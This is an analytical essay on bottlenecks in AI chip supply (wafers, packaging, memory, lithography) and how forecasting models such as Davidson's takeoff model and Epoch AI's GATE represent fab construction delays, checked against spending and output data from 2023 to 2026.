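Companies named different bottlenecks during the year. On an earnings call in January, TSMC's managers said the supply of the company's wafers, not electricity, was the main limit on AI, according to StatementDog's summary and transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. At about the same time, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that the "really tight" parts of the supply chain were in memory. Micron had said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what its key customers wanted. In June, Wei told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). A month later, he said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth.

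Wei's July statement makes packaging the most likely bottleneck for the second half of 2026. The statement is specific, and a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate how much the company is holding its customers back. The case isn't conclusive, because memory was also very short. In July, ASML took high memory prices as a clear sign that more supply was needed, and Micron had already warned that the shortage could last beyond 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC was also short enough of 3-nanometre wafers to add a fab for that process, which it doesn't normally do for a process that is already four years old.

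For a forecaster, how long a shortage will last matters more than which shortage is worst in a given quarter. TSMC and its competitors can expand packaging substantially within a year. Expanding wafer and memory production requires more fabs and lithography machines, so those shortages will probably outlast the one in packaging. In the transcript *ASML Holding NV*, Fouquet says that chipmakers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

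### Which delays can money shorten?

Money is most useful before construction starts. A company can buy land, apply for permits and put up empty cleanrooms before it knows whether it will need them, and lose relatively little if it doesn't. Higher pay attracts more builders and lets them work in shifts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished a data centre for 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, when a year or two is normal. But a fab is much harder to build than a data centre, and the Arizona delay shows that a project can run short of specialised workers even when it has enough money.

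Money can also overcome chipmakers' reluctance to expand. Past booms have often left the industry with too many fabs, and Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst who says companies fear being stuck with capacity they can't use in seven or eight years. Customers also tend to order more than they need during a shortage. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast but that the forecasts couldn't all be true, and TSMC now sends its own staff to check that customers are building the data centres for the chips they order. Customers take on much of this risk when they pay in advance or promise to buy whatever the fab produces. Construction still takes as long, but it can start a year or more earlier.

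Chipmakers can also get more out of the fabs they have. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips and closing two old fabs to free up space. Both take less time than constructing a new building, but the converted tools no longer make 5-nanometre chips, which are also in demand for AI.

Paying more for lithography machines mostly changes which chipmakers get them. A chipmaker that outbids its rivals can finish its fab sooner, but the rivals finish theirs later, and the total number of EUV machines stays close to what ASML had planned. Higher prices and early orders can persuade ASML to expand, as they did in 2026, but the extra machines arrive only after ASML and its suppliers have done their own hiring, building and testing.

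Learning to run the process is the hardest part to speed up. A larger budget pays for more test wafers, but each one still has to go through the same steps in the same order, and engineers have to see the results before they know what to change. Musk has been planning a giant fab called Terafab. When asked about such newcomers, Wei repeated that there were no shortcuts. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the fab.

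## How do the models represent the wait for factories?

A forecaster can't follow every permit, tool delivery and test wafer for decades ahead, so modellers reduce the whole process to one or two numbers. They have used four devices, which differ most in what happens when investors offer more money:

| Device | What it limits | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | When better chips go on sale | None |
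| Cap on growth | How fast chip output can rise | None once growth reaches the cap |
| Adjustment cost | How cheaply the stock of chips can expand | Faster growth at a steeply rising price |
| Lead-time rule | How soon a large investment produces computation | A longer wait |

### A fixed delay

The Full Takeoff Model has a hardware adoption delay, a fixed wait between finishing a chip design and selling the chip. If the delay is d years:

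FLOP per dollar on sale in year t = FLOP per dollar of the designs finished in year t − d

Davidson sets the delay d to one year by default. This is an average over designs that existing production lines can make, for which he suggests zero, and designs that need a new fab, for which he suggests 2.5 years. If every improvement had one of these two delays, an average of one year would mean that 40% needed a new fab.

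Chips on sale today have already been through this wait, so the delay makes no difference while progress continues at the same rate, but it matters when progress speeds up. If a surge of research raises the growth of FLOP per dollar from 28% to 85% a year, a one-year delay means buyers get another year of growth at the old rate. After that, the chips they can buy offer 57% of the FLOP per dollar they would have without the delay. With a delay of 2.5 years, the figure is 24%.

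A delay in building fabs sets effective compute back by much less than the delay, because its other terms keep growing. If spending grows at 30% a year and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, a one-year delay makes effective compute reach later targets about four months late, and a 2.5-year delay makes it 11 months late.

The delay ends when the first chips go on sale. A reader asked Davidson whether the model had a separate setting for the time needed to make hundreds of thousands of chips and build a supercomputer. He replied that it didn't, but that a new chip still takes months or years to become a significant part of the world's computing power, because fabs can make only a limited number each year.

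He also agreed that the wait could be longer if toolmakers such as ASML had to build factories of their own first. A fixed delay can't represent this, because it stays the same whether the industry is building one fab or twenty. Even a delay of 2.5 years looks short compared with the four to five years that recent leading-edge fabs have taken. But a company can start building before its engineers have finished the new process, so part of the construction time may pass before the delay begins.

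Longer delays also make software more important relative to hardware, as Davidson accepted. Developers can use a better algorithm on the chips they already own, but they have to wait for a fab to make new chips before they can benefit from a better chip design.

### A cap on growth

Davidson's model also limits how fast the world can make more chips. The limit applies after what he calls wake-up, the moment when investors recognise AI's economic potential and spending growth jumps. He assumes that buyers would then pay for as many chips as the industry could produce. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, his central guess is that output would grow at a continuous rate of 22% a year:

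chips made in year t = chips made in the year of wake-up × e^(0.22t)

Here t is the number of years since wake-up. Output doubles every 3.2 years and rises ninefold in ten years, no matter how much money is available. Growth continues until the world spends 10% of its economic output on computation, which was about $10 trillion a year when he wrote.

Davidson took the 22% from evidence that he considered only weakly relevant:

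| Evidence | Growth per year | Range he drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5% to 20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15% to 30% |
| Wartime munitions output | Mostly 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Fab construction times of 2 to 5 years | 35% to 14% | 10% to 25% |

He gave the first row the least weight, because weak demand had held the industry's revenue back. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. He would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%.

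TSMC could grow faster than the industry because it could take customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry can't do. Its capital spending grew by 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, so Davidson doubted that higher prices explained most of its revenue growth. But its workforce grew by only 8% a year, and he thought output couldn't rise by 30% a year for long without faster hiring. The munitions figures come from the Second World War, when governments refitted existing factories to make weapons. Existing factories couldn't be refitted to make advanced chips, and the supply chain for chips is far more complicated than the one for munitions.

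The last row depends on the assumption that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. Dividing 0.69 by the doubling time gives growth of 35% a year if a fab takes two years to build and 14% if it takes five. Davidson pictured the staff of each existing fab helping to build another while training people to run it. He called the assumption aggressive, meaning that it probably makes growth too fast.

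Construction time alone doesn't determine growth, because the number of fabs that companies start also matters. Suppose that each year the industry starts new fabs equal to a fraction k of those already running, and that each takes T years to build. The fabs opening this year are the ones that companies started T years ago, when the industry was smaller. If the number of fabs grows steadily at a rate g, then:

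g = k × e^(−gT)

Solving this for a few values gives the growth rate:

| New fabs started each year, as a share of those running | Growth if a fab takes 4 years | Growth if a fab takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 35% | 17% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 43% |

Davidson's assumption matches the 35% row when a fab takes four years to build. If construction took two years, his assumption would require the industry to start new fabs at twice that rate, 69% of the existing number each year. At the original rate, halving the construction time would raise growth from 17% to 22%, not to 35%. Faster construction adds little growth when companies start few fabs. The supply of lithography machines and trained engineers probably limits how many they can start, so evidence on that supply would be more useful for setting the cap than evidence on construction times.

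The cap also covers all chips, so AI chip output can grow faster by displacing other chips, as it has since 2023. AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so their output could rise eightfold without new logic fabs if memory and packaging kept up. For this reason, Davidson dismissed the 30% growth of the AI chip market as evidence. His model handles the shift separately, through the share of the world's computation used by the largest training run.

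### Yearly output and the installed stock

Developers run their software on the installed stock, which is every working chip in the world, and each year's output adds to that stock. Davidson estimated the growth of output and used it as a stand-in for the growth of the stock. Output and the stock grow at the same rate once output has grown steadily for long enough, but when output growth speeds up, the stock's growth rate takes years to catch up.

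Suppose the world has 250 chips, loses 30% of them each year and makes 100 new ones. After a year it has 175 old chips and 100 new ones, so the stock has grown by 10%. If output had also been growing by 10% a year, this could continue indefinitely. Now let output grow by 25% a year instead, which is about the same as Davidson's continuous 22%:

| Years after the change | Growth in yearly output | Growth in the stock |
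|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |

The Full Takeoff Model's code tracks output and stock separately. Davidson found that this slowed the transition from partial to full automation slightly.

How closely the stock follows output depends on how long chips last. In steady growth, the stock equals yearly output divided by the sum of the growth rate and the loss rate. Davidson assumed that the stock was twice a year's production, which would be right if output grew by 20% a year and 30% of chips were lost each year. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* also uses a loss rate of 30%, which it takes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's GPUs failed after about 2.8 years on average, although the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. One machine from that period is weak evidence of how long chips last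 in today's data centres. If today's chips last longer, the stock is larger relative to output and responds more slowly to new fabs.

The stock also explains much of software's advantage. If a new design doubles the performance of each chip, a year's output in the example adds the equivalent of 200 old chips instead of 100. This raises total computing power from 275 to 375, a gain of 36%. An algorithm that doubles efficiency would immediately double the usefulness of the whole stock.

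### A rising price for faster expansion

*GATE* has no fixed wait and no cap. It makes computation more expensive the faster the stock expands:

I_Q = Q/(χaH) × ((1 + a × I_q × H/Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the stock, measured in operations per year, and H is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can do. I_q is the value of the new chips at normal prices, and I_Q is what buyers pay for them. The parameters a and χ (chi) determine how steeply the cost rises. By default, a is 2 years and χ is 4.

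The formula is easier to follow with x for the new chips as a share of the existing stock. With the default values, buyers pay the normal price multiplied by:

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/(8x)

For a stock worth $100 billion at normal prices, the cost of adding to it at different yearly rates would be:

| New chips as a share of the stock | Value at normal prices | Total cost | Multiple of the normal price |
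|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $13 billion | 1.3 |
| 30% | $30 billion | $69 billion | 2.3 |
| 50% | $50 billion | $188 billion | 3.8 |
| 100% | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 |
| 300% | $300 billion | $30 trillion | 100 |

The price rises much more steeply than it does for other equipment and buildings. In the same model, adding 100% to the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price.

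Epoch AI set *a* to 2 years based on VerWey's construction times, which leave out the time before construction and most of the ramp to full output. It had no direct evidence for χ. It had used an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and chose 4 for χ because a chip supply chain is harder to expand. Users of the model can set *a* from 1 to 4 years and χ from 3 to 5. Across those ranges, the price of adding 100% to the stock in a year varies from 2.3 to 156 times normal.

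Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for the reasoning behind the formulas. He also thought it was useful to write down a definite formula because other economists could then debate it.

One fault is that the formula measures expansion in operations rather than chips. Suppose fabs are adding 50% to the stock each year when a new design doubles the performance of every chip without changing its normal price. The same number of chips now adds 100%, so their price rises from 3.8 to 10 times normal, even though the fabs are processing no more wafers. In the model, better designs therefore raise prices as if they put more strain on the fabs.

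### Why GATE recommends investing $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's annual output. Actual plans were much smaller. Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI announced that year, came to $500 billion.

In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Potlogea and Ho explain that employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and that AI could take over much of that work if it could do every task. Bringing full automation forward can therefore be worth a very high price. By default, the planner knows exactly how much computation each level of automation needs, so there is no risk of building too much.

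Adjustment costs reduce the number of chips the planner gets for its money, but they never stop it from buying more. When spending is already very high, multiplying it by 16 roughly doubles the number of new chips. The planner will pay this if the extra chips are valuable enough, and the chips arrive without any wait for construction. In reality, no amount of money could have bought that much computation in 2025, because the fabs to make it didn't exist.

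Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result more realistic. Assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research hardly changed the initial investment. When they had the planner also assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above what companies were spending. They couldn't identify the main reason for the gap, but suggested future regulation, taxes and the cost of robots as possible causes. They also accepted that the model might be wrong in ways that investors could see.

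They still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. That evidence is weak at best, because the model ignores the delay between investing money and getting chips. When Epoch AI launched *GATE*, it called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advised readers to use the results only as a qualitative guide. It also accepts that limits on chip manufacturing could slow growth in ways that a rising price doesn't fully represent.

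### A longer wait for larger investments

A few months after releasing that model, Epoch AI proposed a rule of thumb that does include waiting. Each tenfold increase in the amount a company invests in computation adds about a year to the lead time, which here runs from planning a project to putting the resulting AI model into use. The rule comes from estimates of what a company has to wait for at each scale:

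| Investment by one company | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | About 2 years |
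| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

Between $30 million and $300 billion there are four tenfold increases, and the wait grows by four to five years.

Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. That stock was growing 2.2-fold a year and would have reached $1 trillion around 2030 at that pace. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

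The size of this shift depends on whether investors wait for one project to pay off before starting the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so the rule adds only 1.8 years to the lead time. If OpenAI kept placing orders on the old schedule, each would arrive a little later than the trend implies, and the trillion-dollar cluster would slip to about 2032. If it instead expanded to $150 billion first and waited for the results before ordering the rest, the cluster would slip to 2034, even if judging the results took no time. Interpolating from the table, the first step would take nearly four years and the second about five.

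Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps like these, because nobody knows what such large investments will earn. But it is unsure how much this would slow them down. Better tests of AI's economic value might let investors predict the returns without waiting for each system to go into use. Companies or governments could also shorten lead times by spending more at the start, though there is little evidence on how much time that would save. Epoch AI's estimates aren't quite consistent either. It mostly uses a year per tenfold increase, but at one point it gives eight months and calls four plausible. At four months, orders on the old schedule would arrive only about seven months late.

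Epoch AI applies the rule to a company's total computing stock, not to its largest training run. In 2025 it thought the biggest developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

A weakness of the rule is that it treats each company separately, even though they share fabs. Ten companies each investing $30 billion need about as many chips as one investing $300 billion. The table would give each a lead time of two to three years, although together they might need a new fab, which takes four or five. Epoch AI notes that several AI companies may have to share TSMC's output, but the rule has no term for total demand.

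### What the devices leave out

None of the devices fully represents an investor who must commit to a fab years before knowing whether AI will earn enough to pay for it. Suppose a building programme costs $300 billion and has an even chance of returning $500 billion or nothing, depending on whether demand for AI holds up. The expected return is $250 billion, so building everything at once loses $50 billion on average. If the investor can spend the first $30 billion on a trial that reveals the answer, it needs to spend the other $270 billion only if demand holds up. The expected profit is then half of $230 billion, minus the $30 billion for the trial, or $85 billion. The trial makes the project worthwhile, but if it takes two years, the fabs open two years later.

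Davidson's cap leaves out uncertainty about future demand because it assumes that buyers will pay for whatever the industry can make. GATE's optional uncertainty setting comes closer to representing it. The setting gives the planner several possible relationships between computation and automation, and the planner discards those that the evidence rules out. But the planner can still turn money into chips without a construction delay, whereas a real chipmaker has to act on forecasts that are four or five years old by the time its fab reaches full output. The lead-time rule includes the wait, but it assumes that investors will proceed in steps and doesn't calculate when they should do so.

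These ways of modeling the wait also assume that chip output never collapses. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop production. If output in the earlier example fell from 100 chips to 40, the stock of 250 would shrink by 14% in the first year instead of growing by 10%. If output then recovered at Davidson's 22% a year, it would take more than four years to return to 100. The formula in GATE would let the planner replace the lost chips as quickly as it was willing to pay for them. Forecasters could include such an event by giving it a probability each year and guessing how much production would survive.

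People usually test how much a delay matters by changing it in the model and leaving every other setting alone. One critic of Davidson's model pointed out that this is reliable only if whatever changes the delay doesn't also affect the other settings.

The critic's example was Davidson's claim that a slower transition from 20% to 100% automation means full automation arrives earlier, if the computation it needs stays the same. This is true in the model because a wider gap between the two levels means AI reaches 20% with less computation and starts to help with research sooner. But the gap might be wide because some tasks are especially hard to hand over to AI. In that case, AI would probably also be a poorer substitute for human researchers, and developers might have less scope to make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer. When the critic changed these settings along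 with the gap, full automation arrived later.

The same problem affects the factory settings. Suppose a shortage of lithography machines lengthens the hardware adoption delay from 1 year to 2.5. If FLOP per dollar is growing at 28% a year, buyers lose a year and a half of progress, so each dollar buys 34% less computation. The shortage would also slow the growth of chip output. If that growth fell from 22% to 14% a year, output after ten years would be 55% lower, and the computing power of that year's chips would be 70% lower once the longer delay is included. A forecaster who changed only the delay would miss more than half of this loss. Developers would probably also respond to the shortage by putting more effort into algorithms, offsetting some of the loss. Changing many settings at once helps only if the forecaster also specifies how they change together.

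## What happens when spending surges, and what happened from 2023 to 2026?

In Davidson's model, spending surges at "wake-up", when governments, technology companies and armed forces recognise how valuable AI could become. He believed that even AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. The market for AI chips was then worth about $20 billion. Once powerful people shared his view, he expected them to raise spending as fast as they could until it reached trillions of dollars a year.

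Davidson thought this would happen by the time AI was producing that much value, and probably sooner, after impressive demonstrations. He assumed it would come before AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, because by his rough calculation automating that share would already raise world output by a quarter.

### How fast could research budgets grow?

After wake-up, Davidson expected yearly research input for chips to grow at 17%, up from about 4% between 2000 and 2020. His precedents in the *Takeoff speeds report* are mostly government programmes and single companies:

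| Precedent | Growth per year, after inflation |
|---|---|
| US military research, 1950–1962 | 15% |
| US civilian research, 1950–1966 | 17% |
| US space research, 1954–1966 | 36% |
| Chip research | 10% at first, about 4% recently |
| ASML's research, 2016–2021 | 17% |
| Nvidia's research, 2016–2021 | 19% |
| TSMC's research | 4% to 5% |

Neither example is a close match for a whole industry, because space research started from a small base and a single company can hire its rivals' engineers. Davidson also noted that scientists published almost a hundred times as many papers on covid-19 in June 2020 as in January, though he doubted the newcomers added as much as the experts. He thought enough people could move into chip research from physics, materials science and finance to double the field every three to four years. Growth below 8% or above 35% a year would have surprised him.

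In the model, spending on chip research can grow to 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year when he wrote. That is more than the world then spent on all research, and reaching it at 17% growth a year would take about 20 years.

He chose 25% for algorithms. The field was smaller, with yearly spending of perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion, and research input in the branches he had data for was already growing by 20% to 42%. He would have been surprised by less than 15% or more than 40%.

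### Why chips respond slowly

Progress follows cumulative research input, which barely moves when a budget first starts to grow faster. If yearly input has long grown at a rate g, the total so far is one year's input divided by g. At 4%, that is 25 years' worth of research at the current level. Counting the current year's input as 1, and letting growth switch to 17%, the growth rate of the total t years later is:

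e^(0.17t) ÷ (25 + (e^(0.17t) − 1)/0.17)

Multiplying by the r of 5.2 for chips gives the growth of FLOP per dollar:

| Years after the switch | Growth of yearly input | Growth of cumulative input | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| 5 | 17% | 7% | 37% |
| 10 | 17% | 11% | 55% |
| 20 | 17% | 15% | 80% |
| Eventually | 17% | 17% | 88% |

In the first five years, FLOP per dollar rises about 4-fold, compared with 3-fold at the old pace. A forecaster who multiplies 17% growth by 5.2 and applies the resulting 88% from the first year will predict an 83-fold rise, which is 20 times too high.

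Crowding lengthens the wait because it reduces the contribution of large later budgets more than that of small early ones. After ten years, with λ at 0.7 and r unchanged, FLOP per dollar is growing at 44% instead of 55%.

Algorithmic progress responds much faster because the field is young. If yearly research input has been growing at 20%, all past research amounts to only five years' worth at the current level. If input then starts growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, three years later cumulative input would be growing at 83% a year.

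### What if budgets jump?

In Davidson's model, research budgets grow faster over time but never jump. He worried that it might therefore underestimate chip progress. If yearly chip research doubled overnight, cumulative input would immediately grow at 8% a year instead of 4%, and FLOP per dollar at 42%. If yearly research instead grew by 17% a year, reaching those rates would take six years. With λ at 0.7, crowding would reduce the growth in FLOP per dollar to 34%, but the response would still come years earlier than in the model.

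A company can quickly double its research budget, but not its staff of experienced chip engineers. Much of the money would at first go to higher salaries, so research input would rise less than spending. Spending on chips themselves is easier to raise suddenly, and it jumped in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put the growth rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

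### The forecasts against events

Wake-up had no single date, but by 2026 much of what Davidson described was happening. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still couldn't get enough computing power to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Davidson had cited projections that the AI chip market would grow 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion.

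His forecasts for the period after wake-up can be set against what happened, with all rates continuous:

| Quantity | Davidson's forecast | Growth from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 97%, later 22% | Up to about 120% |
| World chip output | 22% | 36% for TSMC's 2026 revenue, including price rises |
| Yearly chip research | 17% | Roughly 9% from 2022 to 2025, before inflation |
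| Yearly algorithm research | 25% | 110% to 139% for computing costs at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The first figure is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute after removing the growth in FLOP per dollar. Developers also got more compute by using shorter number formats, so their spending probably grew somewhat more slowly than this figure. Davidson's forecast of spending growth was close.

TSMC's revenue is the best available guide to leading-edge production, but an imperfect one. In July the company forecast growth of more than 40% for 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's US$100 billion bet*, 2026), and by October it had raised its forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It left its capital spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion, so the extra sales didn't come from extra investment that year. For 2027, analysts expect capital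 spending of $75 billion on average, and up to $90 billion, according to Zhang. Those figures are 21% to 45% above the middle of the 2026 range. TSMC has about 25 building projects under way, so output should keep growing for several years, but most of that capacity will arrive after 2026.

The figure for chip research is the weakest because it assumes that research stayed at 13% of revenue, which would mean that spending rose from about $80 billion in 2022 to $105 billion in 2025. In the model, growth in FLOP per dollar should have kept slowing in the early 2020s because cumulative research was growing more slowly. Growth in FLOP per dollar sped up instead, and three years of larger budgets are too few to explain that.

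Davidson's forecast was furthest off for the AI laboratories. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its computing costs are growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These costs include serving customers, but even if the share going to research halved over the period, Anthropic's research computing would still have grown by more than 120% a year, about five times the rate Davidson forecast. The field as a whole grew more slowly than the leading laboratories, which drew staff and chips from elsewhere.

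### Taking chips from other users

The laboratories' computing has also grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise, or about fourfold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that all AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed more recently, to 2.6-fold over a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). A slowdown would be expected after the jump of 2023, because the stock's growth rate gradually falls towards the growth rate of yearly additions.

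OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI computing at the start of 2026, based on a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). If it kept quadrupling its stock each year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world after five years. Its rivals want the same chips, so this pace will have to end sooner. Epoch AI notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that speeding up production enough to sustain the laboratories' growth would require dramatic economic changes.

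AI computing as a whole can outgrow chip production in the same way, by using fab capacity that once served phones and computers. To see how long this can last, a forecaster needs to measure AI's share of production consistently. Shares of revenue are misleading because AI chips sell for more than other chips. Epoch AI counts wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes. The four largest designers of AI chips used 12% of the wafers supplied for chips sold in 2025, or roughly 400,000 out of about 3.3 million. The true share is slightly higher because the estimate leaves out chips that Google and Amazon had in stock or in production.

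Suppose that the computing power of each year's new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold, and that better designs get 50% more computing out of each wafer every year. AI companies then need 67% more wafers a year. Let the total supply grow by 25% a year, the ordinary annual equivalent of Davidson's 22% cap:

| Year | All wafers (millions) | AI wafers (millions) | AI's share | Left for other chips (millions) |
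|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 21% | 4.1 |
| 2029 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 38% | 5.0 |
| 2031 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 67% | 4.1 |
| 2032 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 90% | 1.6 |

AI would need more than the entire wafer supply by 2033. From then on, AI's wafer use could grow only as fast as the total supply, and the yearly growth in new computing power would drop from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold. In practice the slowdown would start earlier, because phone makers would pay a great deal to keep their last wafers and data centres themselves need other advanced chips.

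For the first four years, other buyers get more wafers each year even though their share is falling. They start to lose wafers when AI's share multiplied by its growth rate exceeds the growth rate of the total supply. With these growth rates, that happens when AI's share passes 37.5%. If the total supply grew by only 10% a year, other buyers would start to lose wafers in 2027, and AI would need the whole supply by about 2030.

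Output of these wafers rose by about 50% a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than in either case. At that pace, AI could keep expanding for two decades before it used the entire supply. But sustaining 50% growth would probably require starting new fabs faster than the lithography supply could support, so the 25% case is more plausible for the longer term.

### The memory shortage

AI companies have already taken enough memory capacity to hurt other buyers. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). If AI buyers held half the supply and wanted 50% more the next year, total output would have to grow by 25% that year to keep everyone else's supply level. Memory makers can't expand that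 quickly without new fabs.

IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026, and to fall again in 2027. Buyers of cheap phones suffer most, since memory makes up a larger part of those phones' cost. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

These forecasts are good evidence that AI is displacing other uses of memory, though AI may not have caused all of the fall. In July, TSMC's chief executive blamed both component prices and economic uncertainty for weakness in consumer markets, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼美國投資 1,000 億美元！估有望再增建 4 座晶圓廠* (2026). The forecasts also don't show that phone makers are running out of advanced logic wafers. If phone makers build fewer phones because memory is too expensive, they also need fewer processors, so the memory shortage may even free some logic capacity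 for AI.

Slow construction explains the memory shortage at least as well as a deliberate strategy does. Bateman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues that memory makers are keeping supply scarce on purpose. They had allocated all of their 2026 capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in advance, and they earn gross margins of 60% to 70% on it. High margins do give them a reason to expand cautiously, especially after earlier booms that ended in gluts. But ASML expected its sales to memory makers to rise by 75% in 2026, which would be surprising if they didn't want to expand.

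### Higher prices or more chips?

If suppliers respond to a surge in spending by raising prices, the extra money buys less computing than it would have at the old prices. In the phone market, for example, IDC expects the average price to rise by 29% in 2026, so total spending would rise by about 11% even though the number of phones fell by 14%. Part of that price rise comes from the disappearance of cheap phones, which raises the average even if no model costs more.

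Spending on AI is also an imperfect measure of how much hardware is bought. Micron's estimates of the HBM market, which Epoch AI uses, rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but we can't tell from them how much of the increase was extra memory rather than higher prices. At a gross margin of 65%, memory that costs $350 to make sells for $1,000. At a margin of 40%, it would sell for $583, and the same budget would buy 71% more. Investment by cloud companies is an even less reliable measure, because it also pays for buildings, power contracts and equipment that won't run for years. Bateman cites projections that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 will be delayed until 2028, largely because of a lack of electricity.

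Counting chips gives a clearer picture, although the counts are estimates. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled, so each chip was about 21% more powerful on average. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of the growth in computing power came from making more chips. This is only one quarter of one product line, but it suggests that suppliers were expanding output and not just charging more.

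For AI chips in general, added computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar rose 49% a year, which implies that buyers spent about 68% more each year after inflation (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). The share of that money that bought extra chips is less certain, because Epoch AI estimates chip volumes by dividing revenue by estimated average prices. If prices rose faster than it assumed, computing power grew by less than 2.5-fold.

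### What the sell-off implies

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Reuters listed worries about financing and the returns on AI spending among the causes (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026).

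Chip spending is more vulnerable to a loss of lending than to a fall in share prices, which doesn't directly take money from a company that pays for chips out of its profits. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The bonds equal more than 40% of the companies' expected investment, though some may refinance old debts. If lenders withdrew, the companies would have to cut spending or use much more of their own cash.

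Demand for AI hadn't obviously weakened. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But they wrote before the sell-off, and customers who use AI heavily at today's prices might not pay enough to cover the cost of new data centres. Chipmakers and cloud companies have already committed to much of the construction planned for 2027, so spending will most likely keep rising that year, though more slowly than in the trillion-dollar projections. A sharp cut is more plausible from 2028.

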